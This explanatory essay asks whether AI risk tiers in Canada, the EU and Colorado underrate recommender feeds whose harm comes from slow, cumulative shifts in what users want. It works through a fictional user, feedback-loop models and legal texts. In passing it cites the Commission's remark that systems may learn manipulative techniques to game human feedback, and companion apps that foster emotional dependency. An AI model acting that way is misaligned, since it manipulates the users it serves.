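# Classifying risk when harms come from slow, cumulative shifts in what people want

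## The question and the argument behind it

AI risk classification sorts AI systems by the harm they might do. A typical scheme uses a rule to assign each system to a risk tier, and whoever builds or runs a system in a higher tier has greater duties. Canada's federal government and the European Union both use tiers. The question is whether such schemes rate a system too low when its harm comes slowly, through small changes in what its users want.

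Suppose a woman named Ruth installs a short-video app in January. Her favorite way to spend a free evening is singing with her choir, followed by phoning her sister, with looking at her phone a distant third. She then watches the app's feed most evenings for a year. The videos are mostly about dogs and house renovation, and a moderator reviewing every one would find nothing to remove. By December her order of preference has reversed, and she would rather watch than sing. She likes her evenings and has no complaints, and when the choir writes to ask her back, she feels no pull to return.

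In *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, 100 TikTok users donated viewing histories that averaged 332 videos a day, or about 121,000 a year. The 347 users in an earlier study, *Leveraging Rights of Data Subjects for Social Media Analysis* (2023), watched a median of 90 a day, or about 33,000 a year.

Now suppose that a bank's software wrongly refuses Ruth a loan. The bank has a dated record of the refusal, there is a standard for calling it wrong (she would have repaid), and Ruth has a reason to complain and something to ask for. None of this is true of the change in her evenings. The per-decision stakes, meaning the harm that a single decision or output could do, are high for the loan and close to zero for any one video. But the videos may have cumulative influence, the total change that many outputs make in a person when each alone changes little. Under the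 EU's AI Act, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, according to the European Commission. Recommendation algorithms are one tier lower, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Ruth is fictional. Her story does not show that a feed would do this to anyone, or that it would be bad if it did.

### What a recommender system does

The software behind Ruth's feed is a recommender system, which chooses and orders the items a user sees. The definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reprints, covers any full or partial automation that a platform uses to suggest information to people or to set its order and prominence, including search results.

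TikTok (2023) describes how its feed works. A new user picks categories such as pets or travel, or gets a general set of popular videos. The software then ranks videos by how likely that user is to be interested, which it infers from behaviour such as likes, shares, comments and follows. It treats finishing a longer video as strong evidence of interest, and living in the same country as the video's creator as weak evidence. It also mixes in some videos from outside the user's known interests, partly because TikTok accepts that personalisation can make a feed more and more uniform.

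X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published code for its feed, which it released on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight X gives it. Every term concerns one user's reaction to one post, and no term covers what the user will want in a year.

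Each reaction then becomes data for later rankings, which makes the record hard to interpret. If Ruth sees more renovation videos in June than in February, the feed may have adjusted to a taste she already had, or she may have come to like what it kept showing her. TikTok describes only the first process, in which users express preferences and the feed adjusts. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection is compatible with both, because earlier exposure may have shaped the later choice. They add that the same is true of chatbots, since a user's next question may partly reflect the previous answers.

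### Preferences, beliefs, moods and habits

A preference is a person's ranking of options. What Ruth does with her evenings can change for other reasons while her ranking stays the same.

Her beliefs might change. Suppose she hears that the choir has moved to a hall ninety minutes away. She stops going, but she still prefers an evening of singing to an evening of watching, and would return if the choir moved back. Or her mood might change. After a bad day at work she wants only the sofa, and by the weekend she wants to sing again. Habit is harder to spot from outside. After a few months she may reach for her phone right after dinner, before she has considered anything else. She watches for two hours and is annoyed with herself because she would rather have gone out, and on the night she leaves her phone at work, she goes to choir.

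If only Ruth's preference has changed, the choir is still available and she knows it. She is rested and her phone is in a drawer, but she would still rather use it than sing. A rough test is to ask what would bring back the old behaviour. New facts can reverse a change of belief, sleep or time can reverse a mood, and removing the cue can interrupt a habit. If none of these helps, her preference has probably changed.

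Kanwal and Tran (2026) define preference more broadly in *Constructive Alignment*. They count momentary wants as one layer of preference, alongside practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite evidence that hunger and arousal reliably change how impatient people are and how they judge risk, which they treat as changes in preference. By their definition, the change in what Ruth wanted on her tired evening on the sofa would also be a preference shift. The narrower definition, which excludes momentary wants, suits a question about lasting harm, because a want that is gone by the weekend can't be a lasting effect of a year of videos. But their layers do help in judging how deep a change goes, such as whether Ruth has lost her taste for Tuesday rehearsals or no longer thinks of herself as a singer.

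The distinctions also become less clear over time. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. A habit of watching could become a preference for watching in this way.

Rising use of an app doesn't show that people's wants have changed. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) studied 9.2 million video views from 347 users and found that viewing time and the number of videos per day doubled after 80 days. The share of videos that people watched to the end stayed at around 45%. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, summarises a *Washington Post* study of 800 American users, which found that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 in five months. These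 people may have come to want something different, discovered that the app had more to offer than they had thought, or slid into a habit they disliked. Minutes of viewing look the same in each case.

### The four premises

The argument for thinking that tiers miss cases like Ruth's has four premises:

1. Risk tiers reflect the harm that one decision or output can do.
2. In systems that slowly reshape what people want, each output does very little.
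3. These small effects can add up to a large and lasting change.
4. Some of these changes are harms, even if the changed person does not complain.

The conclusion is that such tiers place some harmful systems too low.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are true of the same system. A feed whose tiny effects add up to a harmless taste for dog videos doesn't show a flaw in the tiers, and neither does a chatbot that does serious damage in one reply. Premise 3 is also only about what can happen, so showing that tiers do misplace a harmful system requires an actual example.

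Li and colleagues defend something close to the first three premises, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They hold that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because assessors concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They object to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contains nothing unacceptable. They note that testing with whole conversations does not fix this inference if the testers grade only the final answer. In their hypothetical example, a person keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted, and each time gets a sympathetic, plausible and permissible reply. The thesis is strictly about what output tests fail to establish, so a system that nobody has tested over months may still be harmless.

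In *Affective AI Safety*, a paper on harms to people's emotional lives, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that such harm has already happened. They cite a recommender system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, leading to the teenager's suicide, and they attribute the harm to the accumulation, not to any single recommendation. The case fits the argument imperfectly, since much self-harm content is objectionable on its own and a moderator could have removed it. Ruth's feed is the harder test, because a check on single items would find nothing wrong.

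### What would defeat them

Premise 1 fails for any scheme that grades a system by what it does over months of use, and it is open to doubt even for EU law. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the AI Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which doesn't limit harm to a single decision. Outside the law, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) rates TikTok's recommended content "High" risk overall as a product, so a rating need not depend on the stakes of each decision. The premise depends on how regulators assign the tiers that carry legal duties.

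Premise 2 would be false if the harm came from a few powerful outputs. Perhaps one video in March, by a singer Ruth admired who had given up choirs, caused most of it, and the other hundred thousand had no effect. An assessor who looked at outputs one at a time could in principle find the cause, and a scheme built on per-decision stakes would only need better sampling.

Premise 3 can fail in many more ways. Small pushes can cancel out when they point in different directions, fade between one evening and the next, or level off. Viewing time seems to level off. Gallagher reports that heavy users in the *Washington Post* study stayed at around four hours a day throughout. A change may also be real, large and lasting without the feed having caused it. Ruth might have tired of the choir anyway. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chatbots. If someone grows more isolated while using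 an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Determining the cause requires a baseline, which is an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system.

Premise 4 is partly a claim about value, so usage data alone can't refute it. Changing what people want is often harmless. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and public-health work on smoking as cases where institutions shape preferences on purpose. Li and colleagues grant that advice often aims to change people, and they mention studies in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. They conclude that an assessor must name an adverse outcome before calling a change harmful. None of this contradicts the premise, which requires only that some of the changes be harmful.

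The more serious threat to it is the view that a person's own present judgement is final, so that if Ruth is content in December, nobody else can say she is worse off. Ifländer and colleagues reject this view. Their definition of affective harm includes effects that the person does not recognise as harmful, and they argue that someone whose emotional responses a system has reshaped may be unable to notice what she has stopped caring about. That is plausible, but if Ruth's contentment doesn't count against a claim of harm, something else must be able to, or onlookers could call any change they disliked harmful. One candidate is whether the influence was manipulative, meaning that it bypassed or exploited her judgement.

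If all four premises hold, some systems sit in too low a tier for the harm they do, but whether to move them up is still an open question. Each tier carries its own duties. The European Commission's list for high-risk systems under the AI Act includes logging, documentation, good data and human oversight. These make sense for a loan, where an employee can review a refusal and overturn it. An employee who reviewed Ruth's feed the same way would approve each dog video, because the harm comes from the videos' cumulative effect. Heavier duties could also make the feed less useful to people whom it leaves unchanged or better off, and Li and colleagues ask for safeguards that preserve useful assistance and informed choice. A regulator who accepted the conclusion might therefore leave feeds in their present tier and add a separate duty to measure what happens to users over a year.

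## What existing risk tiers measure

Premise 1 is about how regulators have written their rules. Canada's federal rules, for example, turn risk into a score with a fixed number of points for each topic.

### Canada's score

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it must fill in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department has taken to manage that risk. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. The department's score, as a percentage of that maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

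A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a single 15% deduction from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points is at 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

Higher levels carry more duties. Under the April 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. That wording also ties each level to how long the effects last, from Level I decisions, whose impacts are often "reversible and brief", to Level IV decisions, whose impacts are often "irreversible and perpetual". The current version of the questionnaire, from May 28, 2026, still counts the reversibility and duration of the decision.

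Duration here means how long the effect of one decision lasts, so it doesn't cover a case like Ruth's. If a department wrongly refuses someone a disability benefit, the assessor considers whether anyone can undo the refusal and how long the person will go without the money. An assessor who rated Ruth's feed one video at a time would correctly mark the effect of each video as reversible and brief.

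Canada's levels don't depend only on harm to the person. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points together, while those about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, are worth up to 55. A feed with the maximum for data would score 33%, which is enough for Level II, even if every video scored zero for impact. However, these extra points have nothing to do with accumulated influence.

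The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which makes slow harms in particular easy to underrate. Departments complete the first assessment at the start of the design phase, before anyone can have observed what a year of use does to people. They must update it on a schedule, and the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients, so later evidence can still raise the level.

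None of this applies to Ruth's feed, because the directive covers only administrative decisions, which an authorised official makes under legal powers and which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A company that picks videos isn't making that kind of decision, so Canada's tool doesn't grade feeds at all.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act applies to private companies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe four risk categories. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and the rest have none.

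A system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside check under EU safety law, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

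Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Evidence of how the system has affected its users is not considered at this step. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. It would be high-risk because an employer could use it to sort job applications, for example, regardless of how confiding in it every night for a year affects a user.

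Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This phrase is good evidence for premise 1, since it implies that listed systems do harm mainly by influencing decisions. To qualify, a system must meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or improving the result of a task a person has already finished. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret all four narrowly and appear to allow no others, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

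A listed system that profiles people can't use the exemption. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their preferences, interests and behaviour. Recommender systems do this constantly. *From Categorical to Contextual* (Nannini, 2025) argues that the profiling rule therefore fails to distinguish processing data from influencing people. A loan scorer and a music recommender both profile people, but only the loan scorer controls access to credit. Nannini worries that the rule puts the same burden on useful personalisation as on manipulation, and gives companies a reason to prefer systems that don't personalise.

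This criticism is fair for a university's course recommender, another of Nannini's examples, because education is on the list. It is much weaker for the music recommender. Profiling keeps a listed system in the high-risk tier, but it doesn't make an unlisted system high-risk, and recommending music or video isn't a listed use.

Nannini would have courts consider how much a recommendation influences the final decision, how easily people can reverse the outcome, whether they can see how the system models their preferences, and how much control they keep. By this test, a music recommender poses minimal risk because listeners can easily skip a song. But Nannini notes that with news feeds, each reading choice is easy to change, while the cumulative effects on someone's worldview may persist. The same could be true of music, since skipping a song wouldn't reverse a change in taste that built up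 over a year of listening.

Nannini also objects that the high-risk duties suit systems that decide about individuals, whereas the main risks of recommenders are collective, such as polarisation. The change in Ruth accumulates over time in one person, rather than across people as those collective risks do. If it harmed her, it would do so even if nobody else used the app.

Social media feeds were almost included in Annex III. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament's version of the annex included the recommender systems that the largest social media platforms use for user-generated content. This would have put a feed like Ruth's in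 the same tier as a loan scorer.

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission dropped the item, and the final Annex III has no entry for social media feeds. Their reasons are unclear, but they may have thought that the Digital Services Act was enough, since it already put separate duties on these platforms. Parliament evidently believed that a feed could be high-risk under a law of this kind, so the lower tier for feeds is a political choice and doesn't follow from the idea of risk itself.

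For now, being listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act has few practical consequences. The high-risk duties for listed systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### One interaction or one year

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability in the Act's definition of risk depends on which event one has in mind. The chance that a given interaction causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much larger. If each of n interactions has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is:

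1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is 33,000 (roughly a year of videos for the median user in the 2023 TikTok study), this comes to about 3%.

But the formula assumes that some particular video does the harm, and in Ruth's case none does. Instead, the severity grows over the year. Gasiola and colleagues also discuss this possibility, using the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health.

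Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm would be before how likely it is. As evidence they cite Annex III, which in their view lists only uses with severe impacts. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether risk is assessed over one post or one year, because a harm that looks trivial per post would be excluded before anyone considered the number of posts. Providers also have an incentive to choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider could collect very little data and then treat any harm it hasn't observed as having zero probability. Canada's rule about unknown answers creates a similar temptation.

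### The ban on manipulation

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2, 2025, but its high-risk duties don't apply yet. One of the bans, Article 5(1)(a), could cover a slow change in what someone wants. The European Commission's guidelines set out four conditions that must all be met, and require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

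First, someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Any commercial feed or chatbot meets this condition.

Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or learn to use them to game human feedback. Its examples of subliminal techniques include altering users' sense of time in a way that makes them impatient and dependent, which is close to a common complaint about endless feeds. But it classes personalised recommendations as persuasion rather than manipulation when the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. Ruth's feed would probably count as persuasion if it clearly explained its rankings and had settings that worked, but it is less clear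 how an opaque feed would be classed.

Third, the technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. In paragraphs 76 to 78, the Commission requires a substantial impact and excludes minor influence.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Here the Commission does count harm that accumulates. It notes in paragraph 88 that psychological harms may build up over time without being obvious at first, and in paragraph 92 it counts the cumulative effects of many actions when judging severity. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, and even brief, reversible effects may count if they happen often. Under paragraph 84, which mentions addiction-like behaviour,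 it doesn't matter when the harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely.

*Recital 29*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU law, supports this reading because it includes harms that "may be accumulated over time". The European Commission reprints the recital and cites it for cumulative effects when it explains the ban on manipulation. It does so even though one could argue that the quoted words apply only to the neighbouring ban on exploitation, Article 5(1)(b), since they follow a sentence about exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation.

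The harm can accumulate, but the distortion has to be substantial, and the Commission does not say over what period to measure it. If each week of watching made Ruth one percentage point less likely to go to choir practice, and the effect never wore off, a 90% chance of going at the start of January would fall to 38% by the end of December. An assessor would find a substantial change over the whole year but only minor influence in any one week. Judged by the week, the case would fail on the third condition before anyone considered the accumulated harm.

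The text gives some support to each reading. The ban's phrase "to take a decision" suggests one choice at a time. But one of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions and makes them dependent on it, and it is hard to see how one message could do that. The yearly reading fits the guidelines better overall, because on the weekly reading accumulated harm would count only if each step were already substantial, and the remarks about slow harms would then add little.

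Ruth is a hard case even on the yearly reading. In December she knows when the choir meets, what the app is like and which she would rather do. Her ability to decide seems intact, though her ranking of the two has changed. The third condition could still cover her, because the Commission holds that an informed decision requires understanding the system's possible effects on one's behaviour, and Ruth may have no idea that the feed changed her. But few people know where their tastes came from. If not knowing were enough to meet the condition, it would also cover a lot of ordinary advertising, and recital 29 protects lawful advertising from being treated as manipulation in itself.

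### Colorado's consequential decisions

Some US laws define their scope by the type of decision a system influences. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists seven areas for these decisions: jobs, housing, loans and other financial services, insurance, medical care, education and essential public services.

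"Influence" means something different in Colorado's law than in the EU's ban. In Colorado, it refers to how much something like a credit score contributed to a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The law's test doesn't cover how much a system changed the customer.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though its status is somewhat unclear. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold as a result. The state's October 6 draft rules still kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026)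 still gave January 1 as the deadline in *A view from DC*.

### Three systems under each rule

The table applies these rules to a loan scorer, a music feed and a companion chatbot, meaning one that people use for company.

| Rule | Loan scorer | Music feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | In scope if a federal department uses it to decide about a client | Out of scope | Out of scope |
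| AI Act, Annex III | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles | Not on the list, unless it uses emotion recognition | Not on the list as such, but its features or marketing can put it there |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed if it scores people lawfully | Allowed in the Commission's example | Banned if it manipulates users and significant harm is likely |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope for ordinary conversation; a separate state law covers chatbots |

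The European Commission gives the example of an online music platform that infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressive ones. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, so the ban doesn't apply. But emotion recognition is itself an Annex III use, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. A feed that infers moods from people's faces would therefore be high-risk, while one that infers the same moods from skips and replays would not, even if both played the same songs for a year and had the same effect on listeners.

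Companion chatbots are the clearest problem for premise 1. In one of the European Commission's examples, a companion has human-like features that make people use it more, but it falls outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Another example, of the psychological harm that the ban targets, is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which the Commission links to possible suicidal behaviour. The two might be indistinguishable on the first evening. Whether the second is legal depends partly on what happens to its users over months, which premise 1 says risk tiers ignore.

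Premise 1 is therefore too broad. It fits Colorado's law and, within its narrow scope, most of Canada's assessment. It also fits Annex III fairly well, because of the uses legislators chose to list. It doesn't fit the ban on manipulation, where accumulated harm can move a system into the highest tier. It would be more accurate to say that these schemes give little weight to cumulative influence unless it involves manipulation. This narrower premise still supports the argument about a feed like Ruth's, which may have changed what she wants without using any technique the ban covers.

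## How small effects add up, fade or become permanent

Whether many tiny changes add up to a large one depends mainly on how much of each change remains when the next arrives. Suppose Ruth's feed raises her taste for watching by 0.01 standard deviations a day, where a standard deviation is a unit for how much people differ from one another. If she starts in the middle of the population and tastes follow a bell curve, one day's push moves her past about 0.4% of other people. Some of that push wears off by the next day, and the share that remains is called the retention.

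Call the shift so far D, the daily retention r and the daily push a. Tomorrow's shift is then:

rD + a

Starting from zero, the shift after n days is a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). It stops growing when the amount that wears off each day, (1 − r)D, equals the daily push, so its limit is a/(1 − r). With a = 0.01, three values of r give these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Daily retention | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 49 days | Limit |
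|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.314 | 0.5 |

These cases look the same in a one-day test, although the largest limit is 25 times the smallest. Retentions of 0.9 and 0.98 still look similar after a week. Premise 2 is true in all three cases, because each day's effect is tiny. Premise 3 is plausible only in the last case, where Ruth ends up with a stronger taste for watching than about 69% of people.

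The earlier example in which Ruth's chance of going to choir fell from 90% to 38% in a year assumed that none of the effect wore off. With a weekly retention of 0.9, the total effect of the same push of one percentage point a week would have levelled off at ten points, leaving her with an 80% chance of going.

Long experiments at Pandora, a music-streaming service, suggest that some effects on behaviour have high retention. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The effect was three times what a month-long experiment would have found, according to an abstract of the work from Toulouse School of Economics (2019). If the month-long figure is the effect on day 30, this ratio implies a daily retention of about 0.987. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize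 Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second experiment, in which the number of ads took more than a year to fully affect listening but less than six months to fully affect subscriptions. So retention can differ between two effects of the same cause. However, these experiments measured use of a service, and listeners who tired of the ads may have liked the same music as before.

### When a shift feeds itself

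The daily push may also grow. As Ruth comes to like renovation videos more, she watches more of them, and the feed shows her more in response. Suppose this adds 0.01D to each day's push. With r = 0.98, tomorrow's shift is 0.98D + 0.01D + 0.01. This has the same effect as raising retention to 0.99, and the limit doubles from 0.5 to 1.0.

Feedback is hard to detect early. On the first day, the shift is 0.01 with or without feedback, because there is no earlier shift to build on. After 49 days, it is 0.389 with feedback and 0.314 without. A seven-week trial would therefore show a shift only about a quarter larger with feedback, even though the eventual shift is twice as large.

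If the feedback were 0.02D, it would exactly replace what wears off, and the shift would grow by 0.01 a day forever. At 0.03D, the shift would grow exponentially and pass 36 standard deviations within a year, which is far too large to be a realistic change in anyone's taste for renovation videos.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) derived the same three outcomes for a user who keeps seeing one item: interest settles, drifts steadily or explodes. They then simulated users whose interest in an item rises each time they click on it and falls each time they ignore it. Under this rule, interest always becomes extreme eventually. The recommenders chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its choices to the five items whose appeal grew most with use.

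Continuous random exploration and a growing supply of new items slowed the process. But adding a little randomness to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests accelerated it, because the recommender could find items that had a stronger effect on the user. TikTok's practice of mixing in videos from outside a user's known interests could in principle slow the process or speed it up.

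### The Facebook researchers' model

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at Facebook, models a more realistic recommender. The recommender represents each user and each video as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score, s. A positive score means the user will probably like the video. The recommender is more likely to show videos with high scores, and it updates the user's numbers after each reaction.

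Their main assumption is that people like high-scoring videos slightly more than the software predicts, and low-scoring ones slightly less:

true probability of liking = σ(s) + γ · α · 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here σ(s) is the predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − σ(s) when s is zero or more and σ(s) when s is negative.

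For a user with γ = 0.5 and a video with a score of 1, the software predicts a 73% chance that she will like the video, but the true chance is 85%. Because the prediction was too low, the software raises the score, but at the higher score the true chance is again above the prediction. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.6%, so the gap is almost closed, but it never disappears.

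Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the videos vary enough in their features, this process can stop only if the software's numbers for the user are all zero, meaning that it detects no preferences. From any other starting point, the overall size of those numbers keeps growing. In simulations, a user's chance of liking a given video moved towards either 0 or 1, and more sensitive users changed fastest. Even when only 0.1% of videos were problematic, a user with some initial interest in them became steadily more likely to see them, with borderline videos serving as a bridge.

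All of this depends on the assumed drift, and the proof doesn't establish that real people drift in this way. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test on Facebook with 37,000 users in each group, all of whom had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. One group's feed ranked such videos much lower. That group saw progressively fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. But demoting videos reduces how often people see them whether or not their tastes have changed, so the test doesn't confirm the drift.

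### What limits the growth

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is an implausible prediction. They also question the causation in the Facebook model, where the software's estimate directly affects what the user actually likes. Taken literally, the model implies that Ruth's taste for a video would depend on its score even if she never saw it.

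They start instead from mere exposure, the finding that people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In their model, each exposure moves a person's preference a fixed fraction g of the way towards the item:

new preference = (1 − g) × old preference + g × item

This is the retention model with r = 1 − g and a push of g times the item. If the feed keeps showing Ruth the same item, her taste approaches that item but can't overshoot it, which is a form of saturation. A smaller g slows the approach without changing the limit. If the feed instead picks at random from a balanced range, the pushes mostly cancel out.

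Boredom can reverse a shift in preferences. In a second model, people come to like content that is better than they expected and dislike content that is worse. A feed that repeats a favourite raises expectations until an ordinary video disappoints, and the user's interest then collapses. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychological research they reviewed, so this pattern is speculative. But the research does show that repetition can either increase or reduce liking. In one experiment, each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

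A user's own resistance can also limit the shift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who consume less to protect their original preferences, and finds that they can avoid being persuaded. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this to social networks. The chance that such a user consumes the content falls to zero if the opinions on offer are far enough from the user's own. This defence requires people to notice the drift and mind it, and Ruth does neither.

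Users' ordinary choosiness may matter more. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, discusses automated audits in which software that blindly follows recommendations ends up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. In studies of real users, people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as other websites. A model that leaves out users' ability to reject a video will tend to overstate the effect of feedback.

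### When the effect outlasts the cause

In the linear model, every shift is temporary if retention (r) is below 1, so a permanent change requires some other mechanism. If Ruth deletes the app when her shift is 0.5 and r is 0.98, half of the shift is gone after 34 days and nine-tenths after 114.

Hysteresis means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. Suppose singing wears down Ruth's shift, because each rehearsal reminds her what she likes about it. She quits choir when the shift reaches 0.4, after 80 days, and from then on nothing wears it down. If she deletes the app on day 49, her shift fades from 0.314 to about 0.04 over the next hundred days, but if she waits until day 100, it stays at 0.6.

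In this example, a seven-week trial with a long follow-up would find almost complete recovery. An assessor could correctly call the effect reversible on day 79 but not on day 80, even though the videos on those two days were much the same.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue in *Not all effects are indispensable* that when a trait tends to return to a set point, as happiness often does after a change in someone's life, a small effect on it fades unless it is large enough to create a new set point. Hysteresis is therefore possible, but it needs separate evidence. Scientific American has reported on research in which people kept reproducing an AI's bias after they stopped using the AI. This shows that they retained some of the bias, but not that the change was permanent.

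### Baseball, aspirin and the dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about when small effects matter. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit, in a single turn at bat, comes from differences in skill. The median guess from 61 psychologists and graduate students at Yale was 25%. Abelson calculated the answer from a typical batting average of 0.270, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between players:

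0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.003

In baseball, a batter's skill explains about 0.3% of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat, but it clearly matters over a season because its effects accumulate. Abelson's figures imply that skill explains about 61% of the variation in players' averages over 500 turns at bat. In an unpublished 1986 reply, the biostatistician James Hanley found this contrast less paradoxical than Abelson did, since a single yes-or-no outcome is bound to be unpredictable.

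The analogy between baseball and feeds is imperfect because a change in taste may wear off within months. A hit in April still counts in September, so baseball has a retention of 1. Abelson limited his argument to processes that accumulate, and suggested the persuasive effects of advertising as a possible example.

Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) revived the case for taking small effects seriously in *Small Effects*. They argue that complex psychological phenomena have many causes, each with a small effect, and that small effects can have real consequences when they accumulate over time or reach many people. Reaching many people is different from accumulating over time. If a feed shifts a hundred million people by 0.01 once, the total may matter to society, but no individual has changed much. Ruth's case requires small effects to accumulate within one person.

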